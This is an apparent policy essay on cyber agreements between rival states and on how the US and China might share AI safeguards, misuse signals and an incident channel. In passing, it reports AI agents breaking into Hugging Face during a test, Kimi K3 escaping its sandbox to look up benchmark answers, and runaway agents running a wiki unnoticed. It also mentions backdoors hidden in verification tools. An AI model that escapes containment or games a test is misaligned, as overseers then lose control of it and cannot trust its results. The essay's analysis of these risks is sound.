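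Two other cases fit better. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three people at Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. They dated some of the Trimble theft to January 2016, four months after the agreement, but did not accuse the Chinese government. In December 2018 they charged two members of the group APT10, who they said worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The group had broken into companies that manage other companies' computers, in a campaign that ran from about 2014 to 2018. If the charges are true, some theft continued throughout the supposedly quiet years.

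### Proving a breach

Attribution is the only way to check a promise like China's. An accuser has to show that the hackers worked from China, that the government directed or knowingly supported them, and that the purpose was to help a company compete. FireEye said it never finds a single piece of conclusive proof, so it compares hackers' tools, working hours, language settings and targets until enough clues point the same way.

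Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 90% sure a group is in China, 70% sure that the state was behind it if so, and 60% sure that the motive was commercial if both of those are true. The chance that China broke its promise is then

$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.38$$

Motive is often the hardest thing to establish. Navigation software can guide a missile or a delivery van, and FireEye admitted that it couldn't always tell why someone had stolen data without seeing who used it afterwards. *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from the American think tank CNAS, describes the result as a grey zone. The agreement's narrow wording made it easier for both governments to accept, but also gave China a respectable excuse for much of the hacking it continued to do.

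### Why the hacking fell

The 2014 indictments fit the timing best, since the decline began within months of them. The charges named only five officers, none of whom was likely to be tried in the United States. But they showed every other hacking unit that American investigators could identify people by name. FireEye thought Beijing had probably taken the charges more seriously than many Americans did. The company's exposure of the officers' unit in 2013 had produced no comparable decline at the time.

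The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it explains why Meng hurried to Washington, and perhaps why activity dropped again that summer. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, thought the exposure, the indictments and the threat of sanctions had all helped.

Xi's reform of the Chinese armed forces is another possible cause. The main reorganisation of the military's hackers came too late, on 31 December 2015, but Xi's campaign against corruption had begun by early 2013 and would have made officers more careful about using military computers to steal for a friend's company. However, reform can't easily explain why some groups left American targets alone and went after Russian ones, because a government that only wanted to discipline its hackers would have had no need to spare the United States in particular.

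Segal and Laskai also consider the possibility that Beijing never meant to stop. On this view, it was already moving espionage from easily detected army units to more skilled people at the Ministry of State Security, and it got diplomatic credit for a lull that would have happened anyway. The APT10 case supports this explanation, and the Boyusec case does to some extent, since independent researchers had linked that company to the ministry.

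Their alternative explanation is that China did hold back until relations with Washington got worse. The Trump administration restricted Chinese investment and imposed tariffs, and Chinese leaders may have felt they had little left to gain from the agreement. Geller reports that experts saw the hacking pick up as trade tensions rose.

These two explanations are compatible, as a simple model shows. Suppose that breaking the promise is worth *g* to a state. Its rival would detect and punish the breach with probability *p*, and the punishment would cost *c*. If the state expects to suffer an amount *a* of that punishment whatever it does, it keeps its promise only when

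$$g < p \times (c - a)$$

Suppose *g* is 3 and *c* is 10, again with invented numbers. If *p* is 0.5 and *a* is 0, the expected punishment for cheating is 5, which is more than *g*, so the state keeps its promise. If the state switches to stealthier hackers and *p* falls to 0.2, the expected punishment is only 2. If *p* stays at 0.5 but a trade war brings half of the punishment anyway, it is 2.5. Both are less than *g*, so in either case the state cheats. China's position seems to have changed in both ways between 2015 and 2018. The trade war probably mattered more than Washington intended, because a government can't threaten its rival with a penalty it has already imposed.

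Most likely, indictments and Chinese reforms started the decline, and the threat of sanctions deepened it and produced the agreement. The agreement may have prolonged the lull, since it made any exposed theft more embarrassing for Xi personally. But its separate effect was probably small, and FireEye's data can't isolate it.

Neither government formally withdrew from the agreement. Both reaffirmed its commitments in October 2017 at a new law enforcement dialogue, but the dialogue never met again and the agreement stopped having much effect.

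### Ransomware and the sixteen sectors

In May 2021 a Russian-speaking gang called DarkSide locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut its pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Five weeks later Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he said should be "off limits to attack".

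Putin did not publicly accept the list. The White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021) shows that the two leaders agreed only to have experts discuss what was off limits and follow up on particular cases. Biden said the United States would "respond with cyber" if Russia broke these basic norms, but then denied making any threats. He had asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and Putin said it would matter.

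The list was very broad. The 16 American categories include hotels and shopping centres, as well as government offices and weapons manufacturers, which every intelligence service wants to get into. It is hard to imagine Russia, or the United States, agreeing to leave all of these targets alone. Biden's request that Russia act against criminals on its own territory was more realistic, because it didn't require Putin to restrain his spies.

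Results in the first few months were poor. On 2 July another gang, REvil, used software from the American company Kaseya to lock computers at up to 1,500 businesses. In September the FBI's deputy director said he saw no indication that Russia had cracked down. That same month a gang attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa, although food and agriculture were on Biden's list.

The experts' talks were going better than this suggested. Khramov led the Russian side, and Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, led the American one. *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center, says that by September the two governments had revived cooperation under a 1999 legal assistance treaty they had barely used for years. It adds that American evidence then helped Russia act against three gangs, including REvil.

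On 14 January 2022 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) raided the homes of 14 REvil members. It seized nearly $7 million in various currencies and 20 luxury cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Praises Russia’s Arrest of Ransomware Gang Members* (2022). In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), a senior American official credited the experts' channel and said one of the men was behind the Colonial Pipeline attack.

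So a private channel between hostile governments led to arrests within seven months. But Russia gave up very little by making them. The United States and its allies had already hacked REvil's servers and forced the gang offline the previous October, as Reuters reported at the time. The FSB was therefore partly taking credit for their work when it said the gang had "ceased to exist", a statement quoted by CBS News.

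The timing was also odd, because Russian troops were massing near Ukraine and hackers attacked Ukrainian government websites on the day of the raids. The American official said Washington believed the arrests had nothing to do with Ukraine. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, called them "ransomware diplomacy", meaning that Moscow was showing Washington what it could lose by imposing sanctions. If he was right, Russia was using the gang as a bargaining chip, which weakens the hope that rival states will treat criminals as a common enemy.

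Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Washington pulled out of the working group in March, according to Khramov in TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. The prosecutions continued on a smaller scale. Russian courts sentenced eight of the men to between four and a half and six years, mostly over stolen payment cards, and released four of them in 2025 for time already served. The research company Chainalysis estimates that ransom payments worldwide fell by about 40% in 2022, then passed $1 billion in 2023. The war had disrupted many gangs and more victims were refusing to pay, so there is little basis for crediting the Geneva talks with the temporary fall.

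Russia says that it would resume cooperation on the basis of the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted to, Interfax (2025) reports.

### When such promises hold

The cases differ in ways that seem to matter:

| | US–Russia, 2013 | US–China, 2015 | US–Russia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival agreed to | Exchange information | Not steal trade secrets for companies | Discuss limits and follow up cases |
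| Penalty for failure | None | Sanctions already in preparation | A vague threat of cyber retaliation |
| Who could check | The two governments | Several security companies and the NSA | Victims, and anyone who saw the arrests |
| What ended or weakened it | Crimea, then distrust over the 2016 election | The trade war and stealthier hacking | The invasion of Ukraine |
| Best result | A formal exchange of warnings | Two years or so of much less hacking | Arrests from one gang |

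The 2015 US-China agreement did best of the three, and it had the clearest rule, the most believable penalty and the most outside observers. FireEye and other security firms mattered because they could publish what they found without revealing an American intelligence source. It is harder to judge whether insulation from wider disputes helps, since none of the three really had it. The US-China agreement survived a dispute over the South China Sea but not a trade war, and cooperation with Russia ended within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine.

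Three cases are too few to show which of these features mattered. Four features, each either present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, but there are only three cases, and most of the good features occurred together in one of them. China also had more to lose from sanctions than Russia did, since American trade in goods with China was worth about $600 billion in 2015, compared with about $36 billion with Russia in 2021. The cases may show only that the United States has more economic leverage over China than over Russia, and nothing in the record rules this out.

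Sheehan's view that cooperation doesn't need trust holds up fairly well, since Russia and the United States exchanged evidence on criminals in 2021 while accusing each other of much else. But there is also some support for McGuire's point about verification. Experts still disagreed about whether China had kept its word three years after it made its promise, even though several companies and the NSA were watching.

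For AI-enabled misuse by criminals, the promise to answer requests for help is probably the right precedent, rather than the more famous one about trade secrets. It is closer to what a victim needs, and it is much easier to check because an accuser doesn't have to prove who gave the orders or why. A government that asks the other to shut down a server running an attack knows when it sent the request and can see when the attack stops. In the example above, the chance of proving a breach would rise from 38% back to about 90%, since only the location would still be in doubt.

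Such a promise would need a deadline in hours, because "timely", the word in the 2015 text, is far too vague. Moscow took a couple of days to answer in 2016, whereas some ARTEX attackers needed less than three hours to break in. An answer after two days might help investigators but would come too late to protect the victim.

Penalties would carry over less well to an agreement on AI-enabled misuse. Washington could threaten sanctions over theft that it blamed on the Chinese army, but imposing them because a provincial police force had failed to find a server overnight would look unreasonable. A more natural penalty is to stop answering the other side's requests for help, which works only if both sides regularly need it. Little is publicly known about AI-enabled attacks on China, so Washington may not know how much Beijing would miss American help.

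Arrests are a poor measure of success, because a government can detain a few suspects when it wants something. China detained several hackers at Washington's request shortly before Xi's visit in 2015, according to The Washington Post, and Russia arrested members of REvil when its relations with the United States were at a delicate point. A steady record of answering routine requests would be better evidence, but neither the 2015 dialogue nor the 2021 working group lasted long enough to build one.

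## Can safeguards be shared without sharing attack capability?

Answering requests for help is useful once an attack has begun, but a gang that loses one server can rent another. Better safeguards on AI models might prevent some attacks, and rival governments could help each other build these safeguards. But knowledge about safeguards overlaps with knowledge about attacks, most obviously in tests of hacking ability.

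### How cooperation can backfire

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four dangers of rivals cooperating on AI safety. Research meant to make models safer may also make them more capable. It may help a rival catch up. It may reveal secrets about things other than AI. For example, a study of how AI could attack a country's power grid needs details of the grid. Finally, a partner may abuse its access, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

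The paper examines four kinds of work for these dangers. Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system is true. Protocols are written procedures, such as a rule on when a developer must test a model. Infrastructure is the software and computing power that safety researchers use. Evaluations measure what a model can do.

| Kind of work | Makes models more capable? | Helps a rival catch up? | Exposes other secrets? | Gives a partner a chance to do harm? |
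|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly not | Only if it uncovers something new about a model | Possibly, about chips or data-centre security | A hidden flaw could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Very little | Avoidable with the right subjects | Not directly, though states may slant a standard |
| Infrastructure | Possibly a little | Possibly, but partners could see it happening | Sometimes | Yes, through backdoors or misused computing power |
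| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Yes, if they include ways to get the best out of a model | Yes, for hacking tests | Little from a shared question set, more from joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols are easier because they mostly record what both sides already know, and verification is easier because the two sides can agree in advance on what an inspector may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

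The paper ranks the risks but doesn't compare the benefits. That matters because the exchange advocates most want, on evaluations, is one of the riskier ones. The Carnegie Endowment would have the two governments start with how to test models for extreme risks.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more wary still, pointing out that developers could use a test of hacking ability for training, and that even a better understanding of how models work has occasionally led to more efficient designs. It suggests that Washington avoid technical subjects and discuss risk-management procedures and incident reporting instead. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of workshop proceedings, by contrast treats safety and performance as separate streams of research, and notes that commercial labs often publish their safety work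 for that reason. This is fair for a method of labelling AI-generated pictures, but RAND has the better argument on hacking, because the test measures the dangerous ability itself.

### The nuclear-lock precedent

The United States faced a similar question in the 1960s over permissive action links, locks that stop a nuclear weapon from detonating without the right code. It first wanted them for its own weapons in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, American officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged person might try to fire one, and President John F. Kennedy halted further deployments to NATO allies until there were plans to fit the locks.

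An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as bad for Americans, so Washington shared the basic lock designs with Moscow. Bucknall and colleagues say this worked because both sides clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Later locks are harder to share because they were built more deeply into the weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws the same lesson from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's history of these exchanges, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and considerable trust.

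Washington did not extend the offer to every country. RAND writes that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it were more confident of its control over them. Similarly, a government that trusts its AI safeguards may put a model in charge of more important tasks.

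The precedent of nuclear locks fits some AI safeguards much better than others. A nuclear lock mainly protects the country that uses it, since Soviet leaders had good reason to fear a rogue Soviet officer. Methods for keeping AI agents inside a test environment are similar, because no lab wants its agents to escape. Safeguards against criminal misuse are less similar, because many of the people they protect may be in other countries.

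### Exchanging methods for testing models

A pre-release test of hacking ability consists of tasks, the tools and prompts that get the best performance out of the model, a scoring method, and a rule for what happens if the score is too high. These parts differ a lot in how dangerous they are to share, and the tasks and prompts are the sensitive ones. Bucknall and colleagues mention that telling a model to "think step by step" once improved its results on many tasks, and that developers then built the instruction into products. If a tester finds a similar trick for hacking, hackers can use it to become more effective.

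Sharing the scoring method and the testing rule would reveal much less than sharing the test tasks. The two governments could agree that developers should test each major model before release, repeat the test after significant changes, and report the results in a common form. Each government would keep its own tasks secret, but both could also use a small public set to make their scores roughly comparable. An American official told that a Chinese model had passed would then know what passing meant. Carnegie's complaint that tests in both countries are mostly unstandardised suggests that even this much standardisation would be an improvement.

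Sharing testing software could also help. In a pilot exercise, an international network of government AI safety institutes used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company). These programs run tests but don't themselves contain dangerous ones. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early work on secure environments that let one party test a model without revealing its test questions.

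Rival states could perhaps best begin by sharing advice on how to run hacking tests safely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 drew attention in August 2026 for escaping a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. Advice on isolating a test network and on detecting when a model has cheated would help either country avoid an accident and teach an attacker very little.

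Beijing would learn more than Washington from a wider exchange of test results. American and British agencies can already download and test Chinese open-weight models without permission. They found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step network attack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. Chinese agencies cannot download closed American models, so American negotiators might reasonably ask for something in return for sharing results, such as results for unreleased Chinese models.

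In the United States, the natural body to run this is CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI. RAND reported in January 2025 that China had no single equivalent, though several institutions there did similar work. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because they think the lack of that mix stalled the two governments' 2024 meeting in Geneva.

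### Sharing signs of misuse

When an AI company catches a customer planning to break into a computer system, it usually closes the account, but the customer can quickly open one with a competitor. Companies could make this harder by telling each other what they saw. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but no Chinese developers, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

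Before the September 2026 summit, Reuters reported a US proposal for American and Chinese AI labs to "police themselves" and share information that would help stop AI-linked attacks before they spread. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, which relays the story, notes that it rests on anonymous sources. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue, has separately proposed that the two countries monitor AI agents' activity in real time.

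Companies could do the work themselves. They hold the records and can act within minutes, and neither government would have to see the other country's customers. But self-policing failed in the cases that led to the proposal. According to The Next Web, no monitoring system caught the breach of Hugging Face or a separate swarm of agents that ran a German wiki for two months before two outside researchers noticed. A company that has lost control of its own agents also has a motive not to disclose it.

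Lists of banned accounts are less useful than they sound, because real attackers are rare. Suppose that 1 customer in 10,000 is a criminal hacker, and that a company's monitoring flags 90% of these hackers and 0.1% of innocent customers. The share of flagged customers who are really hackers is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.001} \approx 8\%$$

About eleven of every twelve names would belong to innocent people, many of them probably security researchers. If the company passed on only the names that a second, independent check of the same quality also flagged, about 99% would belong to hackers. The second check would miss some hackers, but falsely accusing someone to a foreign company could do real harm, especially if that company's government wanted to know which of its citizens were using American chatbots.

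It would be safer for companies to share details of the attack itself, such as the address of the server that received the stolen files or the name of a malicious program. These usually identify machines rather than people, and a defender can block them immediately. But each report reveals something about what the company sharing it can detect. An American company that saw Chinese state hackers at work would be unlikely to warn a Chinese competitor, since the warning might reach the hackers. Companies would therefore probably share details only about groups that neither side thinks the other employs.

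The companies would also have to agree on what counts as misuse. American companies ban many Chinese users for distillation or for being in China, and Beijing doesn't accept that either is a security matter. Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to CCTV, said before the talks that the two sides must jointly distinguish real threats from "mere technological competition". Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reports that in the same post the account accused Claude of secretly monitoring users. The accusation complicates this approach, because a company can't detect misuse without monitoring its customers.

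### Early access for defenders, and what happens to the flaws

Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, including the Linux Foundation, which supports software that Chinese companies also use. Patches to that software therefore reach China without the model being shared there. An American company would be unlikely to give such a model to a Chinese bank, but labs in the two countries could still each search part of a common list of open-source programs and report the flaws they find to the maintainers. The former officials Kimmel surveyed rated this among the most feasible subjects for talks.

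Software flaws are dangerous until somebody fixes them. Whoever finds one usually tells the software's maker privately and waits, often 90 days, before publishing it. This works only if the maker keeps the flaw secret.

China's 2021 rules on software flaws make it difficult to share safeguards without sharing attack capability. Manufacturers must report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours, usually long before a patch exists. If an American lab tells a Chinese manufacturer about a flaw, the Chinese government may therefore know about it for nearly three months before customers can protect themselves. The rules also forbid people in China from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Chinese lab could report a flaw in Windows to Microsoft, but could not legally put it in a database that American companies shared.

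The Atlantic Council has good evidence that these reports reach China's security services. In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced them from the ministry to the national emergency response team, and from there to partners that included the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Two other recipients, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the security company Beijing Topsec, had histories of working with military hackers.

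The evidence that hackers then use the flaws is more mixed. In November 2022 Microsoft blamed the rule for Chinese groups using more zero-days. But the security company Mandiant counted eight zero-days exploited by Chinese state groups in 2021, seven in 2022 and twelve in 2023, which is no clear increase. The most direct case predates the rule. In November 2018 a Chinese researcher won a hacking contest in Chengdu with an attack on the iPhone. According to MIT Technology Review, hackers used nearly the same attack to spy on Uyghurs before Apple patched the flaw two months later.

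American agencies also keep some flaws secret, but they don't require companies to report flaws to the state, and officials reconsider the secret ones each year. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how serious the rest were, though software makers had already fixed some of them. EternalBlue, the tool behind WannaCry, exploited a flaw that the NSA reportedly kept secret for more than five years. The government later reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many they held back.

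AI may weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. If there is a chance *r* each year that somebody else finds a given flaw, the share of a stockpile that nobody else has found after *n* years is

$$(1-r)^n$$

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders found about 5.7% of the software flaws in one private stockpile each year. At that rate, 84% of the flaws would still be secret after three years. If AI raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 50%, only 12.5% would be. An intelligence service that kept its flaws secret would then be leaving its own country's hospitals exposed to preserve tools its rivals probably had too. Both governments could respond by disclosing more flaws, even without an agreement, but they could also use them sooner.

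Microsoft's experience suggests how rivals might share information about flaws in the meantime. For years it gave security companies, including Chinese ones, details of flaws shortly before it released the patches, so they could prepare their products. It expelled one Chinese company in 2012 for a leak. In July 2025, after Chinese hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, Microsoft investigated whether another leak had helped them. The next month it stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Those companies now get a written description when the patch comes out. Chinese defenders lose some preparation time, but they still get the patch, which is most of what they need, on the same day as everyone else.

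### Safeguards for open-weight models

AISI warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A developer can't recall an open model, so its best chance to reduce that risk is before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model, and withhold it if it is still too dangerous.

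Moonshot tried the first of these with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice exercises, but tried to keep general coding skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

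Comparing two versions of the same model is a good way to measure the filter's effect, which was real but small. Without the filter, the new model would have gained about 57 points over Kimi K3. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or roughly a sixth. Most of the improvement evidently came from better general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to prevent.

A drop of 9.5 points could matter more in a long attack. Suppose that an attack has five steps, each about as hard as one of Moonshot's test tasks, and that the attacker gets *r* independent tries at each. If the model succeeds at a single try with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability

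$$\left(1-(1-p)^r\right)^5$$

| Tries at each step | Without the filter (*p* = 0.905) | With the filter (*p* = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 35% |
| 2 | 96% | 83% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 97% |

The filter nearly halves the chance of success if the attacker gets only one try at each step, but makes almost no difference if the attacker gets three. Failed attempts often set off alarms, so a filter like Moonshot's would help a bank with a good security team much more than a clinic with nobody watching for them. AISI later found that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated networks with no defenders watching, which is about what one would expect from this.

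Filtering is also less effective if competitors don't do it. According to Constantin, Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. A criminal looking for the best open model for hacking could therefore switch to DeepSeek's and recover about half of the hacking capability that Moonshot's filter removed. This is a decent argument for a common standard, at least among Chinese developers.

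Filtering may work better in biology than in cybersecurity. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that removing material about biological weapons before training kept small models from acquiring that knowledge, even through a good deal of later retraining, without reducing their general abilities. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens is fairly separate from other subjects, but understanding how a program works is already part of understanding how to break it.

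The details of a training-data filter are sensitive because a precise list of what to remove also shows anyone training a hacking model what to include. Developers could share the broad categories they remove, how much hacking ability drops and how much ordinary coding ability suffers, so others could judge whether filtering is worth doing. Developers would have to do the filtering themselves, since only they control the training, but governments could set the threshold above which a model should stay closed.

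Such a threshold would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, and it would also deprive defenders of useful open models. Moonshot argues that these models help organisations inspect old and neglected software, and Hugging Face's team relied on one after the July breach.

### Checking that promised safeguards exist

Safeguards are easier or harder to check depending on where they operate. Those built into an open-weight model are the easiest, because a rival country can download the model and measure its hacking ability. Its inspectors don't need to know which training data the developer removed if the model is no longer dangerous.

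For a closed model that is supposed to refuse certain requests, they can send it samples. If it wrongly agrees to a fraction *f* of dangerous requests, the number of random samples that gives a 95% chance of catching at least one failure is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-f)}$$

About 300 samples are enough if *f* is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. A computer can send that many in an afternoon. But the result applies only to the kinds of request in the sample, and attackers look for unusual ones. A developer might also recognise the inspectors and give them a more careful version of the model. To avoid this, the inspectors would need ordinary accounts, which American companies don't offer in China.

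Monitoring is harder to check from outside because customers can't see it. One option is a drill, in which an inspector uses an agreed account to imitate an attack on a dummy network and records whether the company notices and how long it takes. The company doesn't have to explain how its detection works. But it would want to limit the number of drills, because the results of many drills together would show which attacks it misses.

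Checking what a company trained its model on would require access to its internal records. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed in 2023 that the developer hand over its training data and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The verifier would then repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they lead from one copy to the next. This could in principle show that the developer had filtered its training data, but it would expose the company's most valuable secrets, and no American or Chinese developer is likely to give them to the other government. A trusted third country might run the check instead, or it might be run on a sealed computer that reports only whether the test passed.

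The two sides would also have to trust the checking tools. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state that helps build such a tool might hide a flaw in it that makes cheating look like compliance. They suggest developing the tool in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. The United States and the Soviet Union had a comparable problem with limits on nuclear testing. In 1988, each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion, and in 1990 both countries ratified the treaty that set the limit.

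Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the filter to make its comparison, and every developer that adds safeguards is likely to have a less restricted copy of its model. Inspectors can check the model that customers use, but they can't show that no intelligence service has a less restricted copy, because a secret model, unlike a nuclear test, produces no explosion to detect. McGuire's claim that an agreement with China would be impossible to verify is therefore right about limits on governments' own use of AI. It is too pessimistic about safeguards against criminals, who mostly use the models that companies release, which outsiders can test.

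### Export controls and antitrust law

Laws written for other purposes could obstruct several of these measures. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters could also need permission, according to Chan's AP article *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, with nearly 3 trillion parameters, is above that threshold. The draft exempts access through a company's own servers, according to AsiaOne.

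If Beijing adopts the draft rule, it would have a legal way to stop the open release of a dangerous model, which no agreement with Washington now provides. The rule could also stop a Chinese lab from sending an American partner a tool for finding flaws in software they both use.

The United States has used similar powers on its own companies. China Money Network (2026) reports in *China's Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* that the Commerce Department, citing national security, at one point told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the restriction. Officials who worried about a foreign engineer using these models are unlikely to approve early access for a Chinese bank. Reporting a flaw is easier because American controls on hacking tools contain exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident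 response.

Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to sharing warnings. American regulators said in 2014 that companies are unlikely to break the law by exchanging technical information about cyber threats, as long as they don't exchange prices or business plans. An agreement among competitors to delay releasing their models until all of them had passed a test would be riskier, because a court might see it as restricting competition. A government could avoid that problem by making the test a legal requirement, but the Trump administration has so far been reluctant to do so.

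## The US–China channel for AI incidents

Safeguards will sometimes fail. When they do, the government whose company built the model may know before the victim's government that nobody meant harm. It could send a warning through the US–China incident channel, but each government's account of the September 2026 summit describes the channel in only one sentence.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi first agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round. Biden and Xi themselves agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024.

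Trump and Xi resumed talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry said they had agreed on a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent spoke of a more specific protocol on non-state actors. But the two sides signed nothing on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

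On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks that were mainly about trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the AI part as the first such dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), from the US Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, reports that Bessent announced a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen in November and an emergency hotline, and named runaway agents as a main concern.

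The two governments released the agreed text on 25 and 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews prints both versions, which are nearly identical. Each provides for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's text kept "AI". China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The difference is harmless in a press release, but in an urgent message a translator might take a "super intelligence incident" to mean something much more serious than a stray AI agent. The two sides should therefore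 agree on a definition in both languages.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

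Bessent's speech of 10 November and the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen nine days later brought more remarks but no published wording on how the channel would work. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The understanding on military decisions is known mainly from Bessent. AsiaOne quotes him saying both that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" would start without a human. A ship's gun that automatically fires at an incoming missile would break the first version but not the second. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

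It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that as the exchange. But neither Trump nor Bessent mentioned a session of the dialogue in his account, and as of early December there is no public sign that the channel is operating. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

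This record can also be read more hopefully. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. He may be right, and two months is a short time to set up a secure link between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in about ten weeks in 1963, but the Cuban Missile Crisis had given them a reason to hurry.

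### Hotlines and unanswered calls

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. The link was a pair of teleprinters, although people call it the red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate carefully and think before answering. Operators tested the link every hour.

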